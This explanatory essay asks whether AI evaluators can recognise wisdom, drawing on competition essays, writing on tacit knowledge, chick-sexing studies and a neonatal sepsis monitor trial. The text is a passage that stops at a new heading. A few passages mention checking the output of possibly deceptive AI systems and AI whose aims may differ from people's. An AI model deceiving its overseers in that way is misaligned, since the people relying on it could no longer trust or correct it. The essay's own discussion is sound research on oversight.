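# Can AI Evaluators Recognise Wisdom? Measurable Signals and Tacit Judgement

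## The two arguments and the terms they use

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or approves the work of people or other AI systems. Developers use evaluators to mark answers, choose the better of two drafts and provide feedback that another model learns from. This works well enough when someone can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that runs or crashes. Wisdom is harder to mark. It means good judgement about large, uncertain or novel matters, such as whether a government should sign a treaty or which line of research a laboratory should drop. People who agree that a decision was wise often disagree about why.

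Some writers argue that a machine can evaluate wisdom only through signals that somebody can observe and measure (the measurability argument). Others argue that recognising wisdom is hard to automate because it rests on pattern recognition that a person builds up over years and cannot fully state (the tacit-judgement argument). The second name comes from "tacit knowledge", which a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. The opposite is legible knowledge, which someone without the expert's experience can still inspect, measure or check.

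Both arguments appeared in a 2024 essay competition run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes and asked entrants what traps catch thinking that is smart but not wise, how to identify this "in automatable ways", and how to build metrics for it. The judges gave prizes to 14 of the 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*.

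The entrants did not agree on what they were trying to automate. Cotton-Barratt had defined wisdom as something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". He describes a smart but unwise plan as one in which each step follows cleverly from the last, but the planner has forgotten what the plan was for. Delaney, one of the runners-up, objected in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* that this definition fits logistics experts and generals, who reason methodically towards an objective, and that it comes too close to plain good thinking. He proposed instead "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". On this view, someone who presents a flowchart of twenty premises, each with a probability, may be careful and clever but is not showing wisdom. Psychologists, who have built tests to score wisdom, add further definitions. In *Imagining and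 building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues divide it into strategies for managing problems and "metacognitive" strategies, such as intellectual humility, for managing the first set.

The definition of wisdom affects which argument looks stronger. If wisdom is the avoidance of large errors, it shows in results that an evaluator could in principle count, although avoided errors leave little trace. If wisdom is instead a way of arriving at views, results are only indirect evidence of it, and a wise person may be unable to provide any other evidence.

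### The measurability argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A machine can evaluate only what reaches it as data, such as a text, a set of figures or a record of what someone did.
2. Whoever builds the evaluator needs a way of telling its good verdicts from its bad ones, and needs to be able to apply it many times over.
3. Nobody has yet connected the word "wise" with anything observable that would allow this.
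4. So a machine can evaluate wisdom only after somebody has found measurable signals to stand for it.

Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which took second prize, is mainly about the third step. An operationalisation is a definition precise enough to tell people how to do something and how to judge whether they have done it. Ruthenis thinks the lack of one is the main obstacle both to automating wisdom and to getting more people to work on it, since funders and newcomers cannot see what success would look like.

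Ruthenis offers a candidate account of wisdom. Suppose it is one in the morning, you have an early appointment, and you are deep in a book. Another chapter will take fifteen minutes, and fifteen minutes of sleep hardly matter, so you read on. The same reasoning is just as good at 1.15 and at 1.30, and you end up reading until 6.40. A week later you face the same choice. A smart but unwise reader reasons the same way again, while a wise reader remembers where that reasoning led last time and shuts the book. Ruthenis generalises this into a procedure in which you form a plan that looks right, ask what class of plans it belongs to, and predict how plans of that class turn out. In his notation, ordinary planning works backwards from a desired result Y to the actions X that would cause it, written Y → X. Wisdom takes that whole piece of planning as its input and predicts the result of relying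 on it, written (Y → X) → Y.

If this definition were right, an evaluator could ask how often plans of this type, made by reasoning of this type, have worked, instead of asking whether a plan sounds sensible. But the evaluator would need a record of how such plans turned out, and somebody would have to choose the class. A new business idea belongs to the class of exciting ideas that fail and also, perhaps, to the class of ideas from people who know something the market does not. Ruthenis acknowledges that people overuse this kind of "outside view", and says that an even wiser reasoner knows when to set it aside. That seems true, but knowing when to do so requires the unexplained judgement that the definition was meant to replace. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and one of the judges, wrote in comments published by AI Impacts that Ruthenis had identified one characteristic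 thing that wise people do, which overlaps only in part with wisdom.

A more practical approach is to skip the definition and collect examples. In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Recchia names four "wisdom-relevant skills" that a system would need if its main job were to check the output of powerful and possibly deceptive AI systems. The first is detecting plain errors. The second is detecting arguments that mislead without making a false statement, for instance by leaving out inconvenient facts. The third is detecting that a long argument has gone wrong somewhere, even without finding the error, as a pupil can put a solution for x back into the equation and see that the two sides don't match. The fourth is spotting harmful side effects. In his example, a seemingly harmless step in a business plan involves buying nearly the world's supply of a rare mineral that certain cancer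 treatments depend on.

Recchia also describes a way to make some of the data. The builders ask a language model to plant subtle errors in arguments already known to be correct, so that they seem to support a false conclusion, and keep the cases in which the same model is then fooled by the altered argument. They know the right verdict because they know where the error is. He does not claim to know how far the skills would transfer. A model might become very good at finding mistakes in mathematics and logic but stay poor at finding them in philosophy or economics. He says it would be important to learn whether this happens before anyone relied on models to criticise themselves in matters that people cannot check. In her comments for AI Impacts, Linh Chi Nguyen, another of the judges, noted a related omission, which is that the essay does not discuss whether more training data helps with wisdom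 at all.

Recchia and colleagues later built datasets of this sort. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) consists of five, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Each pairs questions with long solutions that experts have either marked as valid or annotated with the particular errors. On some of the tasks, the experts still did better than the best models of the time. The work is solid, but all five fields are ones where an expert can say with some confidence that a given step is wrong, and nobody has annotated a foreign policy in this way.

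Error-finding is therefore a proxy for wisdom, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. It may be a good proxy, since Cotton-Barratt's example of a plan that no longer serves its purpose is close to what Recchia means by an error that accumulates. But an evaluator could catch every slip in a plan and still approve it when its goal was foolish from the start.

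### The tacit-judgement argument

The rival argument begins with the people who already recognise good judgement:

1. People with long experience in a field can recognise good judgement in it.
2. They do so by taking in many cues at once, and they cannot list all the cues or say how they combine them.
3. To automate a judgement, somebody has to write down the rule behind it.
4. So a machine will miss at least part of what experienced people recognise.

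The second step goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" comes from *The Tacit Dimension*, but he gives the fuller reasoning in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), a paper for physicists. A cyclist keeps her balance by a complicated pattern of muscular acts. She must in some sense know these acts, since she performs them, yet she can ride perfectly well with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of what they are. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. The cyclist attends to riding, and she relies on the muscular acts in order to ride. People generally cannot describe what they rely on in this way, and if they turn their full attention to it the performance fails, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

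Polanyi thought that recognition works in the same way. People pick out a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless until the students have practised at the bedside. Taxonomists need many years of professional work before they can place new specimens among the 800,000 known insect species. Rules may help such people, but Polanyi regarded these rules only as maxims, and applying a maxim well is part of the skill. He thought that a complete set of rules for an art would turn it into a mathematical operation, so it would no longer be an art.

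Polanyi supports the tacit-judgement argument less than its defenders usually claim. He grants that motion studies can reveal some of what a cyclist's muscles do. He also cites experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect a shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. The experimenters knew the right ones. So even when a person cannot state what she is responding to, someone else may be able to find it out.

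James C. Scott, a political scientist, extended the argument from persons to places. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he wrote about *mētis*, a Greek word for practical know-how, such as that of a pilot who knows one particular harbour, and about officials who disregard it because they can govern only what they can count. He did much to give the word "legible" its present sense. His best-known case is the scientific forestry of Prussia and Saxony, where foresters treated a forest as a yield of timber, cleared the mixed woodland and planted a single species in rows. The first crop grew very well, but later crops did badly because the trees had depended on undergrowth, insects and soil that the foresters had left out of their tables. Anyone building an evaluator risks missing information in the same way, and also risks reshaping what is measured to suit the measure, as the foresters did with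 the forest.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, applied the argument directly to AI. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert changes gear without thinking about the speed and may be unable to say what it was. The brothers were criticising "expert systems", programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. They argued that an expert who has to produce rules falls back on the ones he learned as a beginner, so a program made of such rules might become competent but never expert. Their argument has held up well for expert systems.

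In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi to explain which jobs computers had taken. He observed that computers had replaced people in clerical and production work, where the steps are explicit enough to program. They had made much less progress with well-paid work that calls for judgement and creativity, or with low-paid work such as cleaning and serving food, where the worker has to adapt to the surroundings. Autor described two ways round this obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a rule-following machine can cope, as they do in factories, or they can use machine learning, in which a machine infers the rule from examples. He was cautious about how much machine learning would achieve. His examples of things that people know how to do only tacitly included identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive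 paragraph, and machines now do both. Many people's phones also unlock by recognising a face, which was Polanyi's own favourite example.

The third step of the argument is false as it stands, because people can automate a judgement without writing down a rule for it. What remains of the argument depends on whether something else about tacit judgement causes trouble, and two of the competition's essays are more useful on that question than the older literature.

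### Automated intuition and the question of trust

Rudolf Laine, who won the first prize, distinguished two ways of arriving at a good answer, in terms he took from an earlier blog post. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot. In simplified notation:

f(x) = the y in A for which R(x, y) is highest

Here x is the situation, A is the set of possible actions, and R estimates how good an action y would be in that situation. A chess program that works through possible continuations before it moves does this, and it plays better the more computing power it has at that moment. Amortised optimisation means applying past experience that somebody, or something, has already distilled:

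f(x) = g(x; φ)

In this formula, g is a function that maps a situation directly to an answer, and φ stands for its settings. Training fixes these settings in advance by adjusting them until g's answers to many past situations are as close as possible to the desired ones. A chess program that has learned from millions of games and picks a move immediately works this way. A much cruder version keeps a list of what people tried in each situation and does whatever worked best. Both methods require most of the effort before a new situation arises.

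Laine claims that a lot of wisdom is amortised. It comes slowly, passes from elders to the young, and is hard to verify. One of his examples is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on, which takes years to acquire and which experimenters have since begun to test. He compares senior researchers, not very seriously, to gurus on mountain tops who give cryptic advice that is worth heeding. Another example is how the Fuegians of South America make arrows. The process has fourteen steps and uses seven tools and six materials, and no single person invented it or could have. Laine says direct optimisation comes with "receipts", meaning one can show that the options were compared and the chosen one scored highest. For amortised wisdom, the only evidence may be that things went badly for people who departed from it.

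None of this implies that machines cannot have wisdom. A trained neural network is close to the purest form of amortised optimisation, and Laine asks whether language models are the peak of wisdom over intelligence. In 2024 he answered, roughly, that they already served many programmers as a wise senior colleague but were poor at judging when their stored experience applied. He expected automation to come more slowly to business decisions and philosophy. His reason, that the quality of the output is hard to judge in those fields, is the second step of the measurability argument.

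Delaney uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of intuition in a machine. Its "policy network", trained on a vast number of games, could immediately propose strong moves for a given position. A separate search then explored how the game might continue from those moves. Without the network, the search would have been hopeless because there are far too many possible games. Delaney likens wisdom to the policy network and careful reasoning to the search. The network's output shows which moves it favours but not why, and he guesses that a language model attached to it would only make up reasons afterwards, as people often do for their own hunches.

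He worries that AI systems might next develop better intuitions than people about important new topics while still not deserving blind trust, either because they are not good enough or because their aims might differ from ours. He would therefore rather build a "Peter Singer AI", which starts from widely shared moral intuitions and works out what follows from them in steps anyone can check, than a "Dalai Lama AI", full of insights nobody can verify. For now, he would leave the intuitions to people. This argument against automating tacit judgement assumes that it can be automated.

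Manley pressed a similar point against Laine, and went further. In his comments, which AI Impacts published with the results, he argued that distilled experience does not separate wise judgements from unwise ones, because both can draw on it. One arrow-maker follows the old method knowing that generations of trial lie behind it and that he is unlikely to do better from scratch. Another follows it out of superstition and would follow a harmful custom just as faithfully. For Manley only the first is wise, and the difference lies in reasoning that can be laid open, or "legibly good epistemics". He adds that what survives need not be good for anybody, since some ideas spread merely because they are good at spreading. (He was commenting on Laine's first version, which tied wisdom to amortised optimisation more boldly than the published one.)

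Laine's published essay gives a kind of answer, using the example of manioc, a mildly poisonous root that some South American peoples prepare by a laborious traditional method. Someone who asked the reasons for the method, got none and took a short cut would have fallen ill about twenty years later without ever learning why. Laine says that people who keep to the method because the tradition has served them well are relying on induction, and that requiring them to understand the philosophy of induction too before calling them wise is asking a lot.

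Manley seems to be right about the word and Laine about the practice. Both overlook that there are two ways to check a judgement. One can inspect the reasons for it or look at how often judgements from the same source have proved correct. AlphaGo's network gives no reasons for its moves, but nobody takes them on faith, because AlphaGo wins. Delaney's worry applies to judgements that have neither reasons nor a track record.

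### Signals, criteria and outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "measurable" as a single property. Three separate things can be legible when somebody makes a judgement, and in a given field, any one of them can be legible without the others.

Input signals are what the judge, human or machine, can look at. Polanyi gives an example of how much they can matter. Investigators showed Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, photographs of a man named Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice. Fuchs hesitated, but he recognised Gold when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. His ability was the same both times, but the photographs lacked whatever he was relying on. An evaluator that had only the photographs would have failed for the same reason, even with a better rule for judging them.

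Stated criteria are rules, in words or numbers, for turning input signals into a verdict. A rubric is a list of such criteria written for grading, often with points or weights. Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers say that experts cannot supply stated criteria.

The outcome record is the evidence people use to decide whether a verdict was right. It may be a diagnosis that a laboratory later confirms, a paper's citations, or an expert panel's decision, which is weaker evidence because it is itself a judgement.

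In the competition, the judges' input signals were the essays, which for the main prizes they were to read, as far as feasible, without knowing who had written them. Their stated criteria were loose. Cotton-Barratt listed four questions, including whether an entry contained good analysis or valuable new ideas and whether it offered something the organisers would be excited to see others build on. A stranger given these questions could not have reproduced the results. There was no outcome record on the day of the announcement. AI Impacts wrote that the competition's greatest success would be to spark further thought. Recchia was already working on the *FindTheFlaws* datasets when he entered, so it is hard to count them in favour of the judges who rewarded him.

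Laine's second formula shows why machine learning can do without the stated criteria. The situations x are the input signals. The outcome record supplies the wanted answers, which the training process compares with the machine's own. The settings φ replace the criteria, and they are a long list of numbers that no person wrote and few could interpret. If the signals are rich enough and the record is good, nobody has to state the rule. But training needs both the signals to learn from and the record to compare the machine's answers with.

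Where one of these is missing, builders look for a substitute. The most common substitute for an outcome record is expert judgement. Chris Leong, who won the third prize, compared several ways of training a wise AI and originally favoured having it imitate people whom the laboratory considers wise. This is feasible, but the whole difficulty then lies in choosing those people. A machine trained this way learns its teachers' mistakes along with their insight, and its builders cannot tell the two apart by measuring how well it agrees with the teachers. Another substitute is a record that the builders create themselves, as with Recchia's planted errors, but it is an open question whether real errors resemble the planted ones.

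The measurability argument is right about signals and outcomes, but it is wrong if it requires the criteria for wisdom to be stated. Those criteria are often unstated, as the tacit-judgement argument holds, but that alone does not prevent an AI evaluator from recognising wisdom.

### When experience produces real skill

The first step of the tacit-judgement argument is that experienced people can recognise good judgement, though sometimes they only think they can. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this problem together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions save lives. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

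They proposed two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can perceive go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fires behave in regular ways, and a fire commander sees within minutes whether he has read one correctly. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events have just as much experience and feel just as sure of themselves, but they can learn little from their surroundings. They concluded that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted.

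Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease himself.

With small changes, both conditions apply to machines. A learning system needs regularities to find, without which it will learn noise, and a record to find them in. But it can pick up cues too weak for a person to notice and apply them consistently. This is why Kahneman and Klein expected simple statistical formulas to beat experts in fields where the regularities are faint.

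In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued that people use the word "tacit" for three different things, a distinction that helps to specify what a machine would have to learn from. Some knowledge is tacit only because the holder keeps it secret or does not realise that the listener lacks it. In his early work, Collins had found that no laboratory built a certain kind of laser from the published papers alone, and that the laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Other knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. An engineer can write equations for balancing that a machine can use but a cyclist cannot. The third kind belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Cycling through city traffic, for example, requires a feel for what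 other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes with time.

The first two kinds need not delay automation for long. Collins thought the third would, because machines do not take part in social life. Language was his central case, but language models have learned fluent usage and many unwritten conventions from text alone, which counts against his prediction. It is less clear how well they follow conventions that are changing or that people seldom write about. Much of what people call wisdom in politics or personal advice seems to be of this third kind.

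Wisdom also looks like the kind of judgement for which Kahneman and Klein's conditions are hardest to meet. Large-scale errors are rare, the situations that invite them tend to be new, and the results arrive late and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Laine counts as wisdom what the Kennedy administration learned between the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis, when it became less ideological and sought a wider range of opinion. He may well be right, but the record consists of one failure and one success, and nobody can rerun the missile crisis with the old habits to see what would have happened. This is as much a problem for an elder statesman who says he knows wisdom when he sees it as for a machine that would have to learn from such a record. Learning is easier in some other fields. In chick sexing, for example, the birds grow up within months,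 and it is then clear whether the person who sorted them on their first day was right.

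## How chick sexers' and neonatal nurses' skills were put into words

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, because males lay no eggs, cost money to feed and keep the females from their food. The comb that marks a rooster appears only about a month later. In the late 1920s the Japanese discovered how to tell the sexes apart on the first day by looking inside the cloaca, the opening under the tail, and in 1934 schools teaching the skill opened in Washington state and California. It is now a stock example of tacit knowledge. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) writes that expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, a post about the paper on the blog The Last Word on Nothing, repeats one sexer's memory of a colleague saying of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

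### Finding the feature

Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studies vision, tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of 18 photographs of their genitals. He failed, as did nearly all the other psychologists he asked. Then a newspaper profile led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how the two researchers watched Carlson sort several hundred birds and then asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. He circled the "bead", a swelling about the size of a pinhead.

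The researchers compared the circled areas and worked out for themselves that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the contrast, and Carlson agreed that it told the sexes apart. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so part of the knowledge had already been put into words. But none of the five other professionals the researchers interviewed could remember being shown a simple diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked.

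Biederman and Shiffrar proposed that this contrast works so well because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas lengths and degrees of curvature seem to change with the viewpoint, and people judge them slowly and badly. On their account, the difference is easy to see, and beginners struggle because nobody has told them which pinhead-sized spot to look at.

To test this, the researchers put the rule on a single sheet that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above. A male's swelling would be round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's would be flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The sheet also had two sketches of each sex and a note that the male's swelling is usually larger.

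Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 photographs, knowing that half showed males. Half of these novices then read the sheet and sorted the photographs again in a new order, without being told how they had done the first time. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, sorted the same photographs. The photographs over-represent rare types, so the researchers also calculated how each group would score if every type appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks.

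| Group | Correct, counting all photographs equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice does not explain the gain, since the novices who had no instructions did slightly worse on their second attempt. They were at a different university from the instructed group, which is a weakness in the design, but this is unlikely to account for a jump of more than twenty points. The pattern of mistakes is even stronger evidence that the instructions helped. Before the instructions, the correlation between the novices' and the professionals' scores on each photograph was 0.21. A minute later it was 0.82, so the novices now tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. This is what one would expect if both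 groups were relying on the shape of the bead.

### What the photographs left out

A minute's reading does not replace a career's experience. A sexer must open the vent with thumbs and forefinger without injuring the chick, looks at the bead for about half a second, and sorts roughly 960 birds an hour. The professionals reported best accuracies averaging 99.4%. Biederman and Shiffrar found this credible because sexers were paid by the number of birds they sorted correctly, and careful records existed.

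One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. A novice with the weighted score of about 90% would have owed the hatchery about $2.60 for every hundred chicks.

The photographs also handicapped the professionals. When a live chick's sex is in doubt, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead and watch its shape change. Still pictures can't show this, so the professionals, like Klaus Fuchs, lacked something they normally relied on. In a few cases, the photography or the printing also made a hollow look like a bulge. All five professionals misjudged one such female, whose bead was in line with the camera.

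The professionals thought they had taken a little over two months to reach 95% accuracy, but more than three years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best. They spent the extra time learning rare "types" of bird. One reported 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. The researchers think sexers recognise these birds by matching them to remembered examples, because the bead's usual contrast isn't visible. They suggest that an album of rare types would speed up this learning too, though they did not make one.

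The short rule is enough to sex most chicks, and the rest take long experience, so the sexers who spoke of intuition were partly right. But much of the skill seemed mysterious because nobody had pointed out where to look, and it took an outsider, with an expert's help, to notice this.

### Interviewing nurses about single cases

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is one of the main dangers to babies in neonatal intensive care. It can kill a premature baby quickly, and its early signs are faint. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes nurses who could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed anything. When researchers asked how, the nurses credited experience or intuition and didn't explain further.

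Beth Crandall, a researcher at the company that Gary Klein founded, set out to get further. She and Roberta Calderwood reported the work in 1989, and Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published it in a nursing journal in 1993. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for finding out what people notice, infer and decide as they do a job. Klein warns that an ordinary interview tends to produce general, idealised answers. The technique that Crandall used, the critical decision method, avoids this by keeping the expert to one real and unusual case. The interviewer goes through the case four times:

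1. The nurse briefly describes an incident in which her skill made a difference.
2. The nurse and the interviewer put the events on a timeline, which lets them check the story for consistency.
3. The interviewer goes back along the timeline with specific questions. What were you seeing and hearing? What were your goals at the time? What else could you have done? If a key feature had been different, would you have decided differently?
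4. The nurse compares what she did with what a novice would have done, and says which cues the novice would have missed or misread.

The last round seems particularly well designed. An expert may no longer be aware of everything she notices, but she has trained beginners and can usually say what they overlook.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter compiled about 70 cues, 25 of which appeared nowhere in the medical literature of the time. Some of the nurses' cues are the opposite of those in adults. In his later book *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein explains that adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, while very premature babies become less so. If a baby has cried every time a nurse lifted her to be weighed, and one day she doesn't cry, an experienced nurse will worry. After the study, the head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach the nursing staff the cues that Crandall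 had learned from them.

In a companion study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the same method for a different illness, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. Interviewers spoke to 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones at three hospitals. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a case in which she had suspected it wrongly and one in which she had missed the early signs.

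Nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones, and almost every early sign also turns up in babies who don't have it. From the interviews, Militello put together something close to a rule:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, make the nurse suspicious, and she starts looking for more.
- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity or more frequent pauses in breathing, usually lead her to call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
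- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, means that she calls the doctor at once.

This improves on the textbook lists, and a new nurse could use it. But one entry under signs of infection is "look of the baby", which the interviews were meant to put into words. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years on the ward may be enough to learn the job.

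The interviews are weaker evidence than the chick-sexing study because they didn't test the nurses' cues. Biederman and Shiffrar gave their rule to novices and counted the right answers. The interviewers collected remembered cases, many of them chosen because the nurse had been right, so nobody knows how often the same cues led to false alarms or how well a beginner would do with the list. Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, later built on the interview method to train doctors to recognise sepsis early.

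### A monitor that reads the heartbeat

Meanwhile a separate group, centred on the University of Virginia, was working on the same problem from physiology rather than from the nurses' cues. They had found that in the hours or days before a premature baby is diagnosed with sepsis, the heart rate often varies less than normal from beat to beat, with brief slowings. A nurse glancing at the heart rate on a screen would see almost no change. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, a 2024 commentary, the average rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute as the diagnosis approached.

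Measuring this is harder than it sounds, because the brief slowings themselves add variation and so hide the loss of it. The group's monitor, sold under the name HeRO, therefore combines three kinds of measurement. One is the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, written s below. Another is their asymmetry, a, which picks up the slowings because they produce a few unusually long intervals. The last is sample entropy, h, a measure of irregularity:

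h = −ln(A / B)

Here B counts the pairs of short stretches of the record that closely match each other, and A counts those that still match when each stretch is one beat longer. A monotonous record, in which most pairs go on matching, gives a value near zero. A logistic regression then turns the measurements into a probability p of sepsis in the next 24 hours. In simplified form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁s + b₂a + b₃h))

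The researchers fitted the weights b to records of earlier babies in Virginia and checked the formula on babies at another hospital. The screen shows p divided by the average risk, so a reading of 4 means four times the average risk.

*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested whether showing this number to staff helps. Between 2004 and 2010, the researchers enrolled 3,003 babies with a birth weight under 1,500 grams at nine hospitals. Every baby had the monitor, but staff could see the index for only half of them, chosen at random. The researchers advised staff to look at the baby and consider blood tests when the index rose, but did not require any particular action. In the table, P is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the index had no effect.

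| Outcome | Index shown | Index hidden | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths, all babies | 8.1% | 10.2% | 0.04 |
| Deaths, babies under 1,000 grams | 13.2% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 10.0% | 16.1% | 0.01 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

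On these figures, monitoring 48 babies saves one life, which would be a remarkably large effect for displaying a number, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers had named days alive and off the ventilator as their main outcome, and the difference in that outcome could easily be due to chance. Mortality was one of four secondary outcomes, and a P value of 0.04 is not strong evidence when several outcomes are tested. Moorman and another researcher also held shares in the company that makes the monitor, although an independent statistician analysed the data.

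Fairchild and colleagues, in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, went back to the trial's data, which included 974 diagnoses of bloodstream infection in 700 babies, to test whether fewer deaths associated with these infections accounted for the lower mortality. Sepsis-related deaths fell from 20% to 12%, according to the 2024 commentary. This fall makes the result more believable, because sepsis is where the monitor ought to help. Staff who could see the index diagnosed slightly fewer babies with proven sepsis, 358 against 379, which is evidence against the objection that their extra blood cultures made the survival rate look better by turning up milder infections. Researchers can't test directly whether doctors began treatment sooner after the infection started, because nobody can tell when an infection in a premature baby starts.

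Later criticism has focused more on how to read the index. In the trial, the average risk of proven sepsis on any given day was 0.62%, so a reading of 4 meant a risk of about 2.5%. Staff who treated every such reading as an infection would be wrong about 39 times out of 40 and would give many babies antibiotics they did not need. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, a 2024 review, adds that the meaning of a reading depends heavily on how premature the baby is. Doctors in Rotterdam therefore use the index as a first filter, as *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* describes. If it rises more than two points above a baby's baseline, they may test the blood for signs of inflammation. If they find any, they take a culture and start antibiotics.

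Newer models predict sepsis better. *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis* (2023) reports that heart rate and blood oxygen together detect sepsis better than heart-rate characteristics alone. In *Validation of three late onset sepsis prediction models*, researchers compared a HeRO-type model with two of their own. The best was a deep neural network that worked directly on the raw intervals between heartbeats, without being given measures of slowings or entropy. Its score of 84.6% for predicting sepsis within three hours means that, given one record from shortly before sepsis and one from a baby without it, the network would rank the first as riskier about 85 times in 100. The network outperformed a written formula by learning its own patterns from the data, whereas the chick researchers had improved on unaided novices by writing a rule down.

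However, better prediction does not necessarily reduce deaths. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, a 2025 review, still cites the large randomised trial for the effect on deaths.

### Two routes to the same verdict

The nurses and the monitor rely on mostly different signs, though they overlap on episodes of slow heartbeat, which are on Militello's list. A heart monitor can't detect that a baby has turned grey or has stopped crying on the scales, but it can detect a loss of variation between one heartbeat and the next, which a nurse can't see. A machine can therefore match an expert's judgement without using the same cues, which counts against the idea that automating a judgement means copying how people make it.

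In Moorman and colleagues' trial, staff looked after the babies in both groups and decided for themselves how to respond to the index. The trial therefore compared nurses and doctors who had the index with those who didn't, and did not show that the monitor could replace the nurses. Testing whether experts know something that is missing from a machine's data requires a different comparison, like the one researchers have since made with emergency doctors.

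The tacit-judgement argument relies on experts being unable to list their cues. The nurses said they couldn't, but then listed dozens when asked about one baby on one shift. "I can't say how I know" may sometimes mean only that nobody has asked in the right way. But we can't say this is always true, given the rare chicks and the "look of the baby".

Both skills also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition. Sexers settled arguments over a doubtful chick by cutting it open on the spot, and a blood culture, though less certain, gives a result while the nurse still remembers what she saw. This feedback is as useful for checking a written rule as for learning the skill. Biederman and Shiffrar's uninstructed novices mostly assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, a sensible guess that is often wrong. Anyone who had put that rule on the instruction sheet would have discovered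 the mistake within minutes. An interviewer could take a retired diplomat through the same four rounds about a treaty and get an equally long list of cues, but would have no comparable way to find out which cues were any good.

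## Emergency doctors compared with a risk score

An expert who is right less often than a machine may still know something that the machine's data lack. Psychologists have compared the accuracy of the two since the 1950s, and the experts have mostly done worse, but these comparisons don't show whether the experts have such knowledge. In 2023, researchers tested for it directly in emergency doctors.

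### Experts against formulas

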